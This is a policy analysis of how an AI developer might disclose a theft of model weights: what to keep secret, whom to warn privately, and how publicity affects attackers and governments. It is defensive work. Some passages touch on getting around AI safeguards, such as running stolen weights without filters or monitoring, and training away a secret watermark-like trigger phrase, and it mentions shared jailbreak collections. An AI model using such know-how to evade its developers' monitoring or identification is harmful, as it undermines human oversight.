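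Some intruders resist removal. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a presentation for the security company Mandiant, described attackers who changed their working hours to match the victim's and counter the defenders in real time. In another example, attackers replaced all their tools and infrastructure within two days. Trend Micro's *Targeted Attack Trends*, a review of 2014, cites a company security officer who saw more attackers turning destructive in response to an investigation. A thief who did this to an AI developer could destroy the logs that show what was taken.

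Silence also lets investigators watch the intruder. A post on IBM's security blog explains that publicity makes attackers abandon the servers they were using, and that defenders may then lose sight of them until they come back with new ones. Security specialists call this trade-off "intelligence gain/loss". But watching is risky when the intruder could take something else, so a developer that has lost one model and still holds a better one has a strong reason to stop watching early.

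Once the developer has locked the intruder out, the thief learns little from an announcement, because he already knows that something went wrong. But an employee who copied the weights may not realise that investigators suspect him, so the news stays sensitive until they arrest him. And if a government's spies found the stolen weights where they were taken, the thief may never have lost access to anything and could believe for years that nobody knows about the theft.

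### How the defender found out

Sources and methods can stay sensitive much longer. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study what states do when they have secret evidence that another state has broken a rule. Publishing the evidence has an "incrimination benefit", such as international pressure on the culprit, and an "adaptation cost", because the culprit and others learn how to avoid detection next time. A state faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma only when publishing would bring both.

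Disclosing evidence can do immediate harm. After Germany released drone photographs during the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders went back to the mass graves to destroy them and scatter the evidence. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American photographs of Soviet missiles helped to unite opinion against Moscow. But Carnegie and Carson quote a US intelligence memo from the following year warning that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States instead kept quiet about signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

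Leaving out the sensitive details gives attackers less information to adapt to, but it can also make an accusation less believable, since states and companies have reasons to lie. This is a bigger problem when publicly naming the thief than when announcing the theft. A developer that admits losing its weights embarrasses itself, so most people will believe it without seeing the logs, but a government that accuses a rival state can't expect the same trust.

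Carnegie and Carson's answer is for the state to give its evidence confidentially to an institution that can keep secrets. The institution checks the evidence and publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia handled American intelligence this way, and the intelligence helped its prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency and found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But states choose what to share, which gives them some influence over whom the institution investigates.

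No such institution exists for stolen AI models. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they checked OpenAI's evidence after the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI was not accusing anyone. A state accused of stealing weights would probably not accept the judgement of two American organisations, so a confidential channel might convince allies but not the accused state.

How long a detection method stays sensitive depends on whether the thief could use the information. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little harm if the target already knows the method, can't avoid it or would learn of it anyway. Any competent thief expects a frontier developer to monitor large data transfers, and Anthropic has publicly described its limits on them, so a developer would reveal little by confirming that it had noticed an unusual transfer. The exact transfer size that triggers an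 alarm is more useful to a thief, at least until the developer changes it. The identity of a spy inside a foreign laboratory can stay sensitive for the rest of that person's life.

Governments also keep secrets out of habit. CSIS (2025), an American think tank, complains that US rules often lead officials to withhold information from foreign allies even when it involves no highly sensitive source. One existing remedy is the "tearline", which the National Intelligence University (2024) describes as the part of an intelligence report that officials have approved for release because it warns the reader without exposing the source. If a spy told a government about a theft, the government could use a tearline to tell the developer which model was stolen without revealing how it knew.

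### Which weakness the thief used

Other attackers would gain most from learning which weakness the thief used, since the thief already knows. This detail stays sensitive until everyone with the same weakness has fixed it. If the problem was the developer's own, such as an account with too much access, that may take days. If it was a flaw in widely used software, the developer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix and for users to install it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effect on research into software flaws, looked at 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives manufacturers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

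*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that publishing a security flaw that had no fix led to more attacks. The study recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine periods in 2002 and 2003, and matched them to a sample of 328 flaws. The estimated increase depended heavily on the statistical method. It was about 0.7 extra attacks per computer per day in the simplest comparison, but only 0.1 in one that allowed for lasting differences between flaws.

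Attackers apparently learned from fixes too, by working out what they repaired. When a flaw and its fix came out together, the first attack followed after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no fix. Even so, after allowing for the passage of time, Arora and colleagues found that fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. They also saw attacks on some flaws more than a year before anyone had published those flaws.

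*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared two ways of disclosing a flaw: telling everyone at once, or telling the manufacturer first. Mitra and Ransbotham used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 companies, according to their summary for the LSE. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more companies, but the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders reacted faster. The total number of attacks was about the same. Immediate publication had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out and defenders were busy.

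Both studies are old, and it is disputed whether attackers have become faster since. *Cloud Threat Horizons* (Mechler and Lister) reports that Google saw the gap between disclosure and attack shrink from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. The *SoK* survey found no noticeable change. But AI has clearly made it easier to work out an attack from a fix. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used publicly available models to turn published Linux fixes into working attacks on Android systems. Those fixes had taken a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

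But keeping a flaw secret doesn't make it safe. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that, of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, attackers had used 29% on or before the day the flaws were published. *M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its fix comes out. This average does not show that announcements cause faster attacks, because it includes attackers who found the flaws themselves. A thief who used an unknown flaw to steal a model is one of these attackers, and can keep using it against others until it is fixed.

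Publicity can also force a slow manufacturer to act. Earlier research cited by Arora and colleagues found that manufacturers released fixes sooner after early disclosure. Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory in *To Disclose or Not?* to show that full publication is better for society under some conditions. Neither finding justifies publishing the weakness in the first announcement of a theft. A developer should report the weakness to the manufacturer immediately and publish it once a fix exists, or earlier if the manufacturer refuses to act. Until then, the developer can announce the theft without mentioning the weakness.

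### Whether the copy works and how valuable it is

The thief may not know whether its copy is complete, but it can find out by running the model, which would probably take a state laboratory days or weeks. A developer's confirmation would therefore be useful to the thief only briefly. It could be more useful to potential buyers, who would worry about paying for a fake, because it would help the seller prove that the theft was real. Mistral's chief executive gave a similar confirmation when he said that the leaked "miqu" files came from his company.

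A developer should be more careful if the stolen copy is incomplete. It is safer to give no details about the missing part, because a thief who learned what was missing would know what to come back for until the model was obsolete. The developer also should not bluff by calling a working copy useless. That could mislead the public about a serious danger and, if the company is publicly traded, expose it to a fraud claim.

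The developer should also keep secret how it would recognise a copy of its model. If the thief learned that a secret phrase triggered a particular response, they could try to train the response away. That information stays sensitive for as long as anyone might use the stolen copy.

If customers can already buy access to the model, its value is already public. If the model is unreleased, the thief could learn from a phrase such as "our most capable system" which of several stolen files to use first, and other spies could learn which company to target next. A developer might include such a phrase only to show that it takes the theft seriously. The information stops being useful to attackers once the developer releases the model or competitors catch up, which may take only months at the current pace.

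Other attackers would also learn that such a theft is possible. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, using the history of nuclear weapons, that publicising violations can weaken a rule because states see how often others break it. The effect might be smaller for model weights. Anthropic has already admitted that no frontier developer can stop the most capable state attackers, so foreign intelligence services already have reason to think an attempt is worthwhile.

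### How hacking groups reacted to exposure

The best-documented reaction followed Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), a report that linked a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army. The report described 141 victims and released more than 3,000 indicators, technical traces that other organisations could look for in their systems. It came out late on a Monday evening, and on Tuesday, according to Essner, the group removed its tools, cleared its working files and set up new ways into its victims' networks.

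The group then stopped operating for one to two months and took about six months to return to its earlier pace, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* reported partway through that recovery that the group was at 60 to 70% of its former activity and had regained access to some of its old victims. APT12, which the New York Times had exposed that January, also paused, but by midsummer it was more active than in previous years.

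APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had exposed. Essner noted that the indicators Mandiant had withheld did not change, so Mandiant could presumably keep using them to find the group. This suggests that a defender can publish part of what it knows and still track an attacker. It also fits the view in *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) that attackers can easily change technical traces, while their habits are more stable and harder to change. But Essner also warned that public disclosure made detection harder.

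Exposure also gave Mandiant new information. China publicly denied everything, but SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) quotes Mandiant's view that the groups' behaviour suggested "a possible acknowledgement" of their exposure. Essner reported that all the suspected Chinese groups Mandiant followed had reacted together, and he took this as confirmation that they answered to a central command. Mandiant was judging the effects of its own report, so others may want stronger evidence.

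The level of detail may have affected how attackers responded. Essner said the New York Times' coverage had not stopped the intrusions, whereas Mandiant's technical report had, for a time. APT12's pause after the newspaper exposed it complicates this comparison, but attackers would plausibly react more strongly to a list of their own servers than to a news story. A short announcement of a model theft, with no technical indicators, would therefore probably cause the thief little trouble and teach it little.

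Unlike a weights thief, APT1 needed continuing access to many companies, so a pause of several months gave its victims relief. Exposing a thief that already has a complete copy of a model might delay its attempt to steal the next one, but would not stop it from using the copy it has.

### When silence protects the thief

Silence can also help the thief, because the same intruder may be inside other AI developers' networks without their knowing. In Mandiant's investigations around 2012, 63% of the companies had learned of their breach from an outsider, according to Essner's slides. Detection may have improved since then, but a developer that kept its discovery secret could still leave a competitor exposed for months.

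This is mainly an argument for a limited warning. Other developers need technical details to find the intruder. A short public statement would leave these out, but the first developer can send them privately. However, it may not know everyone the intruder has reached. Mandiant published its indicators partly so that any company could check its own systems, including companies Mandiant had never heard of. A developer in the same position might remove the intruder first, then publish a few indicators that the thief would probably change soon anyway.

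A public notice can also prompt people to share information, as Hugging Face's may have done before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. A thief would not come forward as OpenAI did, but a cloud provider or another victim might.

### Two statements without technical detail

A developer can say a good deal without helping the thief. Suppose it has removed the intruder and wants only to make the theft public. It could publish this:

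> An unauthorised party has copied the weights of at least one of our AI models. We have closed the access we found and are working with law enforcement. We are still investigating and will publish an update within 30 days.

If a statement said the developer had lost "one" model, a thief who had taken three would learn that the developer had missed the other two. The words "at least one" avoid revealing this. "The access we found" is also more careful than "all access". A claim about all access might turn out to be false, and a hidden intruder who read it would learn that the search was over.

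A fuller statement could help readers to judge the danger:

> This spring, an unauthorised party copied the complete weights of a model that we sell to the public. Whoever holds the copy can run it without the filters and monitoring on our service. We have given the government and other AI developers the details they need to check their systems. We are not commenting on who was responsible.

This version confirms that the copy is complete, which the thief has probably discovered already. It gives a season instead of a date, because an exact date could show which of several transfers the developer had noticed. The last sentence reveals less than "we do not know who was responsible", which would let the thief know it was safe for now. Neither statement mentions the weakness or the method of detection. Securities rules let a listed company omit technical detail if disclosing it would hinder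 the company's response.

Short statements invite questions, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack did. A developer should decide beforehand which questions it won't answer, and decline them every time. If it denied one theory about the method and then declined to comment on the next, the thief could guess which one was right.

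## Who needs a warning that the stolen model could be misused?

After a frontier model is stolen, the warning matters most to those who can take specific steps in response, mainly software makers, companies that make DNA to order, cloud providers and allied governments. Most people could do little with the news, so a developer can give the most useful warnings privately. But only public disclosure reaches organisations that nobody has thought to contact, and it may persuade managers elsewhere to take the danger seriously.

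Two thefts of hacking tools, one from the NSA and one from the security company FireEye, show how well such warnings have worked. In both cases, defenders could use a specific remedy, such as a software update, which they would not have after a theft of model weights.

### What each group could do with a warning

Software makers and network defenders already expect attackers to have strong AI. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Learning that a thief has one particular model would add urgency, but defenders still wouldn't know what to fix. They would gain more if the developer let software makers use the model to search their own code for flaws before the thief finds them. If the model is unreleased, software makers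 can't do this without the developer's help.

Companies that make DNA for laboratories are best placed to stop someone from building a biological weapon with a model's advice. Many of them compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. After a warning, they could hold doubtful orders for longer and recheck orders placed since the theft. They may also need to update their screening software, because AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed many such designs. They told the screening companies privately and published the finding in October 2025, after several had improved their software. The improved versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

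A thief without a data centre has to rent the many chips that a frontier model needs. A cloud provider that knew about the theft could look more closely at new customers running very large models. It might not find much, because providers generally can't read their customers' data, and a thief can alter the weights slightly so that they no longer match the original file. A September 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, describes the routes the accused companies used, including resellers that hide users' details and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". A warning about stolen weights could likewise describe the kind of customer to look for.

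Other AI developers mainly need to know about the intruder, who may be in their networks too. They could do less about misuse of the stolen model, since they can't see it running.

Unlike private companies, allied governments could tell their spies to look for the copy, alert their own hospitals and power companies, and arrest a seller or seize a server on their territory.

If warned, the public could install software updates and be more suspicious of convincing scams, but that is good advice even without a theft. Accountability is a better reason to tell the public. METR argues that if AI companies impose risks on people, those people deserve to know what the companies are doing about the risks. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't require telling the public in the first week, before the people who can reduce the danger have had time to act.

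### How the answer depends on the model and the thief

If the stolen model had already been released, defenders may have used it for months, and the main new danger is that the thief can run it without filters. If it was unreleased, it may give the thief abilities that no outside defender has tested.

A model's strengths also affect how quickly people need the warning. If the model is good at hacking, a thief could use it within days. Making a biological weapon would also require materials and laboratory work, which gives screeners more time, but the harm could be far greater. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) notes that in 2025 frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test. The test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and models have improved since.

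States, criminals and leakers would probably use the stolen model differently. A state that keeps it secret would probably use it against the governments and companies it already spies on. A criminal who sells it may not know or care what the buyers intend. Someone who publishes it makes it available to everyone, including people with no money or contacts. The table shows who would benefit most from a warning in each case.

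| Thief | Model strong in hacking | Model strong in biology |
|---|---|---|
| State that keeps it | Allied governments, software makers and the state's usual targets | Allied governments; DNA screeners gain less, because a state can make its own DNA |
| Criminal who sells it | Software makers, cloud providers and foreign police | DNA-synthesis companies, cloud providers and foreign police |
| Leaker who publishes it | Everyone who runs a network | DNA-synthesis companies and health authorities |

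In the first days, a developer often won't know who stole the model. It could first warn software makers if the model is strong in hacking, DNA-synthesis companies if the model is strong in biology, and its own government in either case. It can warn more widely if it learns that the thief is trying to sell or publish the copy.

These warnings lose their value over time. Once a free model can do what the stolen one does, defenders have to prepare for misuse of those capabilities whether or not they know about the theft. If the developer waited a year to warn them, the warning would be of little use.

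### EternalBlue, 2017

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The tools included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, although some officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep secret. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* recounts the Washington Post's reporting that the NSA privately warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, though the Post did not say exactly when.

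Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, without saying who had reported the flaw. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On May 12 attackers used a modified version in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Within hours, hospitals were turning patients away.

The private warning gave Windows users a month to protect themselves before anyone could download the tool. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2017) thought this had prevented a true disaster. The NSA was also right to say nothing publicly before March 14, because users could not fix the flaw until then.

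The silence after the patch came out is harder to defend. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA's warning to Microsoft worked, but that no senior official then told the world how serious the flaw was. To users, the patch looked like an ordinary monthly update, and even some specialists missed its importance. When the tools appeared in April, researchers at first thought the flaws were still open because their test systems lacked the March patches, according to a widely read security account quoted by Fortune (2017).

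The NSA would have given attackers little by stressing the danger in March, since they could already work out the flaw by studying the patch. But the NSA might have had to admit that it had lost the tool. The Hill reported that even after WannaCry, the US government had not publicly acknowledged that the NSA developed the tool. The government could have avoided this problem by having another agency announce that a hostile group had a working attack, without explaining how it knew.

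A stronger warning might not have protected everyone, however. The technology agency of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) issued critical alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch, according to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. But before the attack, the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds* reports that WannaCry disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England. Every infected NHS organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, according to Penningtons' *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*.

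Publicity did not solve the problem either. On June 27, more than six weeks after WannaCry made front-page news, a destructive program called NotPetya used EternalBlue again and caused billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers by stealing passwords, so the damage is only partial evidence that people had ignored the danger.

After a model is stolen, somebody has to check whether the organizations that were warned have acted on the warning. A developer can't inspect hospitals, for example, but a government can ask them for proof.

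### FireEye, 2020

On December 8, 2020, almost as soon as it could offer help, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' security by imitating real attacks. Because it did not know whether the attacker would use the tools or publish them, FireEye released hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules that common security programs could use to recognise the tools. It also listed the known software flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could fix those first.

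FireEye had given the countermeasures to partners and government agencies as well. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on the news in an alert, *FireEye Security Incident*. The alert reached many organisations that had no relationship with FireEye and that a private warning to its customers would have missed.

FireEye's announcement was unusually easy to make because none of the stolen tools used a flaw that was still unknown to software makers, and some were already public. According to a news report reproduced in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020), the NSA's stolen tools were probably more useful to attackers than FireEye's, and attacks made with them cost more than $10 billion. There appears to be no public evidence of serious attacks with FireEye's tools. The countermeasures may have prevented them, or the thief may never have wanted to use the tools.

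The investigation turned out to matter more than the stolen tools. Fortune (2020) reported that FireEye was working with the FBI and Microsoft to find out how the attackers had got in. On December 13, FireEye revealed that they had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the tampered updates, which the attackers had used to break into several US government departments. The countermeasures FireEye had released five days earlier could not have protected any of these victims from the attack.

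FireEye's investigators were already at work before the public announcement, so the announcement should not get credit for this discovery. It may even have given the attackers five days to hide their tracks elsewhere. But if FireEye had hidden the theft from everyone, including the FBI and Microsoft, it would have had less help and would have found it harder to warn SolarWinds' customers without explaining how it knew. An AI developer should therefore treat the way the thief got in as a possible danger to other companies, separate from the danger of the stolen model.

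### What a developer can offer instead of a patch

Microsoft's patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue needed, and FireEye's rules recognised particular tools, but neither approach works against a stolen model. If software makers fix one flaw, attackers can use the model to look for another. They can also use it to write new attack code each time, so defenders have no fixed program to recognise.

After a theft, a developer could give software makers controlled access to the original model so that they can look for the flaws the thief is most likely to find. Anthropic gave selected defenders this kind of access to a Mythos model in spring 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, after holding the model back because of its hacking abilities.

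Defenders who search a program with the same model as the thief might find many of the same flaws. Suppose each search finds a random 60% of the flaws the model can find. If the thief and the defenders each search once, the defenders will find about 60% of the flaws the thief finds. If the defenders search twice, they will find 84%, because they miss each flaw with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Real searches would overlap more, since the model probably finds the same easy flaws first for both sides. Defenders also have the source code and can search many times.

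Fixing the flaws would take much longer than finding them, because manufacturers typically need three to four months. A developer that gave defenders access a month after the theft would leave the thief several months to attack. Giving defenders access also creates more places from which someone could misuse the model. Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, wants public rules for who may use such models early, because improvised access tends to favour a few preferred partners. Those rules would need to be in place before a theft.

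A developer can also share the results of its own tests, such as which kinds of attack the model carries out reliably. That would help a power company decide whether to disconnect old equipment this month or next year. The results would also help the thief, so they belong in a limited warning, not a public statement.

Biology has no equivalent to searching code. Letting more people use the model would not remove the information about pathogens it contains. Screeners could use it to test whether their software catches its designs, as the Microsoft researchers did, but only a few trusted organisations should have that access.

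### Telling the government first: the cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to warn people about a danger without explaining it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, since a thief could use those models to find the same weaknesses.

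The US government used classified channels to tell Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the encryption weaknesses. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the affected algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses, and said that people whose devices update automatically would receive better encryption without doing anything.

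This approach let defenders protect themselves without learning what the weaknesses were. The newer post-quantum standards (encryption designed to resist quantum computers) don't have those weaknesses, so an organisation only needs to move to them. Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, because neither attack affected any system in use.

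But the warning also caused confusion. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research about a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics used in the newer standards. Two days later, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster, because of discoveries it did not describe. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it was unclear whether the agency meant Anthropic's research. A joint statement by US agencies the same day as the NSA's warning said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which was hard to square with the NSA's urgent tone. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin's price plunged. The companies gave their explanation three days after the NSA's warning, when an unnamed US official was assuring people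 that they did not need to hoard food.

A developer announcing a theft could avoid some of this by agreeing on one statement with the government beforehand and saying plainly what the public does and doesn't need to do. Its task would still be harder than the two companies' was. They did not report that any adversary had found the weaknesses, so they could wait while the government prepared. After a theft, the thief already has the model, and no single step, such as changing encryption, would protect everyone from its misuse.

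### Private channels that already exist

The best channel for warning other AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. "Threats" covers unauthorised access to models, including possible culprits, methods of attack and technical traces, so a report of stolen weights would qualify. Members may use this information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving detection or preparing for incidents. The forum designed the arrangement to comply with competition law, which might otherwise discourage rivals from sharing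 secrets.

The agreement is voluntary. Members have shared security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It is not clear that anyone has used the channel to report a serious theft. Mistral and SpaceX's AI business are not members, nor are most software makers or any DNA-synthesis companies. In May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It fears that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report.

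Government AI institutes could help judge how dangerous the stolen model is. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing, including of hacking and biology skills. If either institute had tested the stolen model, its staff could tell other officials within hours which abilities to worry about, without relying on the developer's word. The institutes mainly do research and testing, so other agencies would handle the response. The FBI would investigate the theft, CISA would warn American companies, and intelligence agencies would inform allies.

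The largest gap is in channels for warning about biological threats. Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes that companies and government have ways to share information about cyberattacks but none set up in advance for biological threats. She describes the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 as a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went. A developer that discovered a theft tomorrow could still call the large DNA-synthesis companies, many of which belong to an industry consortium, but it would have to find the right people and convince them the call was genuine.

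Several proposals would fill such gaps. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would receive early reports about dangerous AI abilities and pass them to the agencies and companies able to respond. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) proposes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security run it, so that defenders have as much time as possible before news of an ability leaks. In August 2026 an alliance that includes Nvidia announced plans for its own threat intelligence exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A clearinghouse for new abilities would also work well for stolen models, since defenders need much the same information in both cases.

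A developer can mark a warning sent through any channel to show how widely it may be shared. Security teams do this with labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the individual recipients may read the message, amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear means anyone may see it. The US agencies labeled their distillation warning "clear". A first warning about stolen weights might be red, with an amber version a few days later for the engineers who have to act on it. The labels are a convention with no legal force, so a developer that needs certainty should ask for a signed confidentiality agreement.

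### Would a public warning advertise the model to buyers?

One objection to public disclosure is that criminals and hostile states may not know that a stolen model is available until the developer tells them. This objection is strong only when the thief wants to sell a private copy. A state that took the model for its own use isn't selling it, and nobody needs to buy a model that has already been published. Even a thief who wants to sell has to advertise somehow. The Shadow Brokers announced their own auctions and later offered a monthly subscription to stolen tools, but they made little money despite enormous publicity. Publicity alone does not attract rich buyers, although a model that could speed up AI research might draw more serious offers than a set of hacking tools.

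Publicity can also make the stolen model harder to sell. Under US law, it is a crime to knowingly buy a stolen trade secret. After a public announcement, a company offered a cheap copy of a frontier model would struggle to claim that it had no suspicions. Cloud providers would have a reason to ask questions, and the seller would have to worry that any new customer could be a police officer. This would deter businesses more than hostile intelligence services or terrorist groups.

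Announcing the theft is riskiest when the model is unreleased and unusually good at hacking or biology, because buyers might not know it exists and free models might not match it for months. In that case, the developer should privately warn software makers, DNA-synthesis companies and governments, and give them a few weeks to act before announcing the theft. Meanwhile, it should have a short public statement ready in case one of them leaks the news or the thief starts looking for buyers. The announcement can leave out what the model is especially good at.

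## Would publicity push a government to escalate, or show its resolve?

Publicity could push a government to escalate or show its resolve, because both effects depend on voters who punish leaders for inaction. If voters would punish a president for making an empty threat, a foreign government has a reason to believe the threat. But the same voters could push the president into an unwanted confrontation. The evidence suggests that voters do punish leaders this way, but less than theorists first assumed, and that Americans are less eager to retaliate for hacking than for physical attacks.

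Announcing a theft does not by itself pressure a government to escalate. Naming a foreign state creates some pressure, but only a public threat clearly puts a leader's credibility at risk.

### How a public threat works

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) presents a mathematical model of a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation continues. In the model, the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

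Suppose American spies find that a foreign state holds a stolen model. The president could respond with sanctions and cyberattacks, which would bring a loss of 5 units after subtracting whatever good they did. Letting the theft pass would bring a loss of 2 units, so the president does nothing.

Now suppose the president publicly threatens to retaliate unless the foreign state hands over the hackers, and that breaking this threat would cost another 4 units in lost support. Backing down now costs 2 + 4 = 6 units, which is more than the 5 units that retaliation costs. If the foreign state refuses, the president will retaliate. In general, a leader carries out a threat when

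net cost of acting < cost of letting the matter pass + audience costs

The foreign state cannot see how costly the president finds retaliation. The table compares three possible presidents who face the same audience.

| President | Net cost of acting | Without a threat | If the foreign state defies a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 1 | Retaliates, at a cost of 1 | Retaliates, at a cost of 1 |
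| Reluctant | 5 | Does nothing, at a cost of 2 | Retaliates, at a cost of 5 |
| Unwilling | 9 | Does nothing, at a cost of 2 | Backs down, at a cost of 6 |

If a successful threat has no downside for the president, the reluctant president gains by making one only if the foreign state has more than a 60% chance of giving in. The unwilling president, who would be bluffing, needs more than a 67% chance. Because these thresholds are close, the foreign state learns only a little from a threat about whether the president is bluffing. If audience costs were 6 units instead of 4, the bluffer would need a 75% chance, and the foreign state would have more reason to take a threat seriously.

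### How the threat can trap the leader

A public threat can push even a reluctant president to retaliate. This president never wanted to retaliate and would have lost only 2 units by staying quiet. Once the threat fails, however, the president loses 5 units by retaliating and more by backing down, because the audience that made the threat believable also punishes backing down.

The foreign leader may have an audience too. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that in Fearon's model, one side wins if it becomes clear that its leader would lose too much by backing down. But if both leaders reach that point before either realises the other has, they can end up at war over something neither thought worth a war.

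Publicity can also trap a president more easily than it can signal resolve. A president can feel trapped by voters whether or not the foreign government understands American politics. The threat works as a signal only if that government notices the president's political exposure, judges how angry voters would be, and concludes that the president will act. If it misses any of these steps, the president faces pressure to escalate without having shown resolve.

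With stolen weights, it is also hard to decide what to demand when making the threat. Demanding that the thief delete the copy is useless if nobody can check whether the thief has kept another. The president could claim success and critics could claim failure, both without proof. A threat tied to something visible, such as an arrest or the closure of a named company, would be easier to judge, so it would be a stronger signal but also harder for the president to back down from.

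### Whether voters punish empty threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports the best-known test. American adults were surveyed about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders out but did not. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Many respondents who disapproved mentioned inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence, as the theory predicts.

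The penalty for backing down grew with the level of escalation, but Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that the increase came when a president backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no evidence that a president could raise the penalty before fighting began by displaying force. This is a problem for Fearon's account, in which each step of escalation commits a leader further. It suggests that moving ships or expelling diplomats after a theft might add little to the credibility of a threat.

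Snyder and Borghard doubt that the penalty matters much outside surveys. Survey respondents read about the broken promise directly, whereas real news coverage may focus on something else. They searched crises since 1945 for a case in which a public opposed military action and then punished its leader for not carrying out a military threat, but found none.

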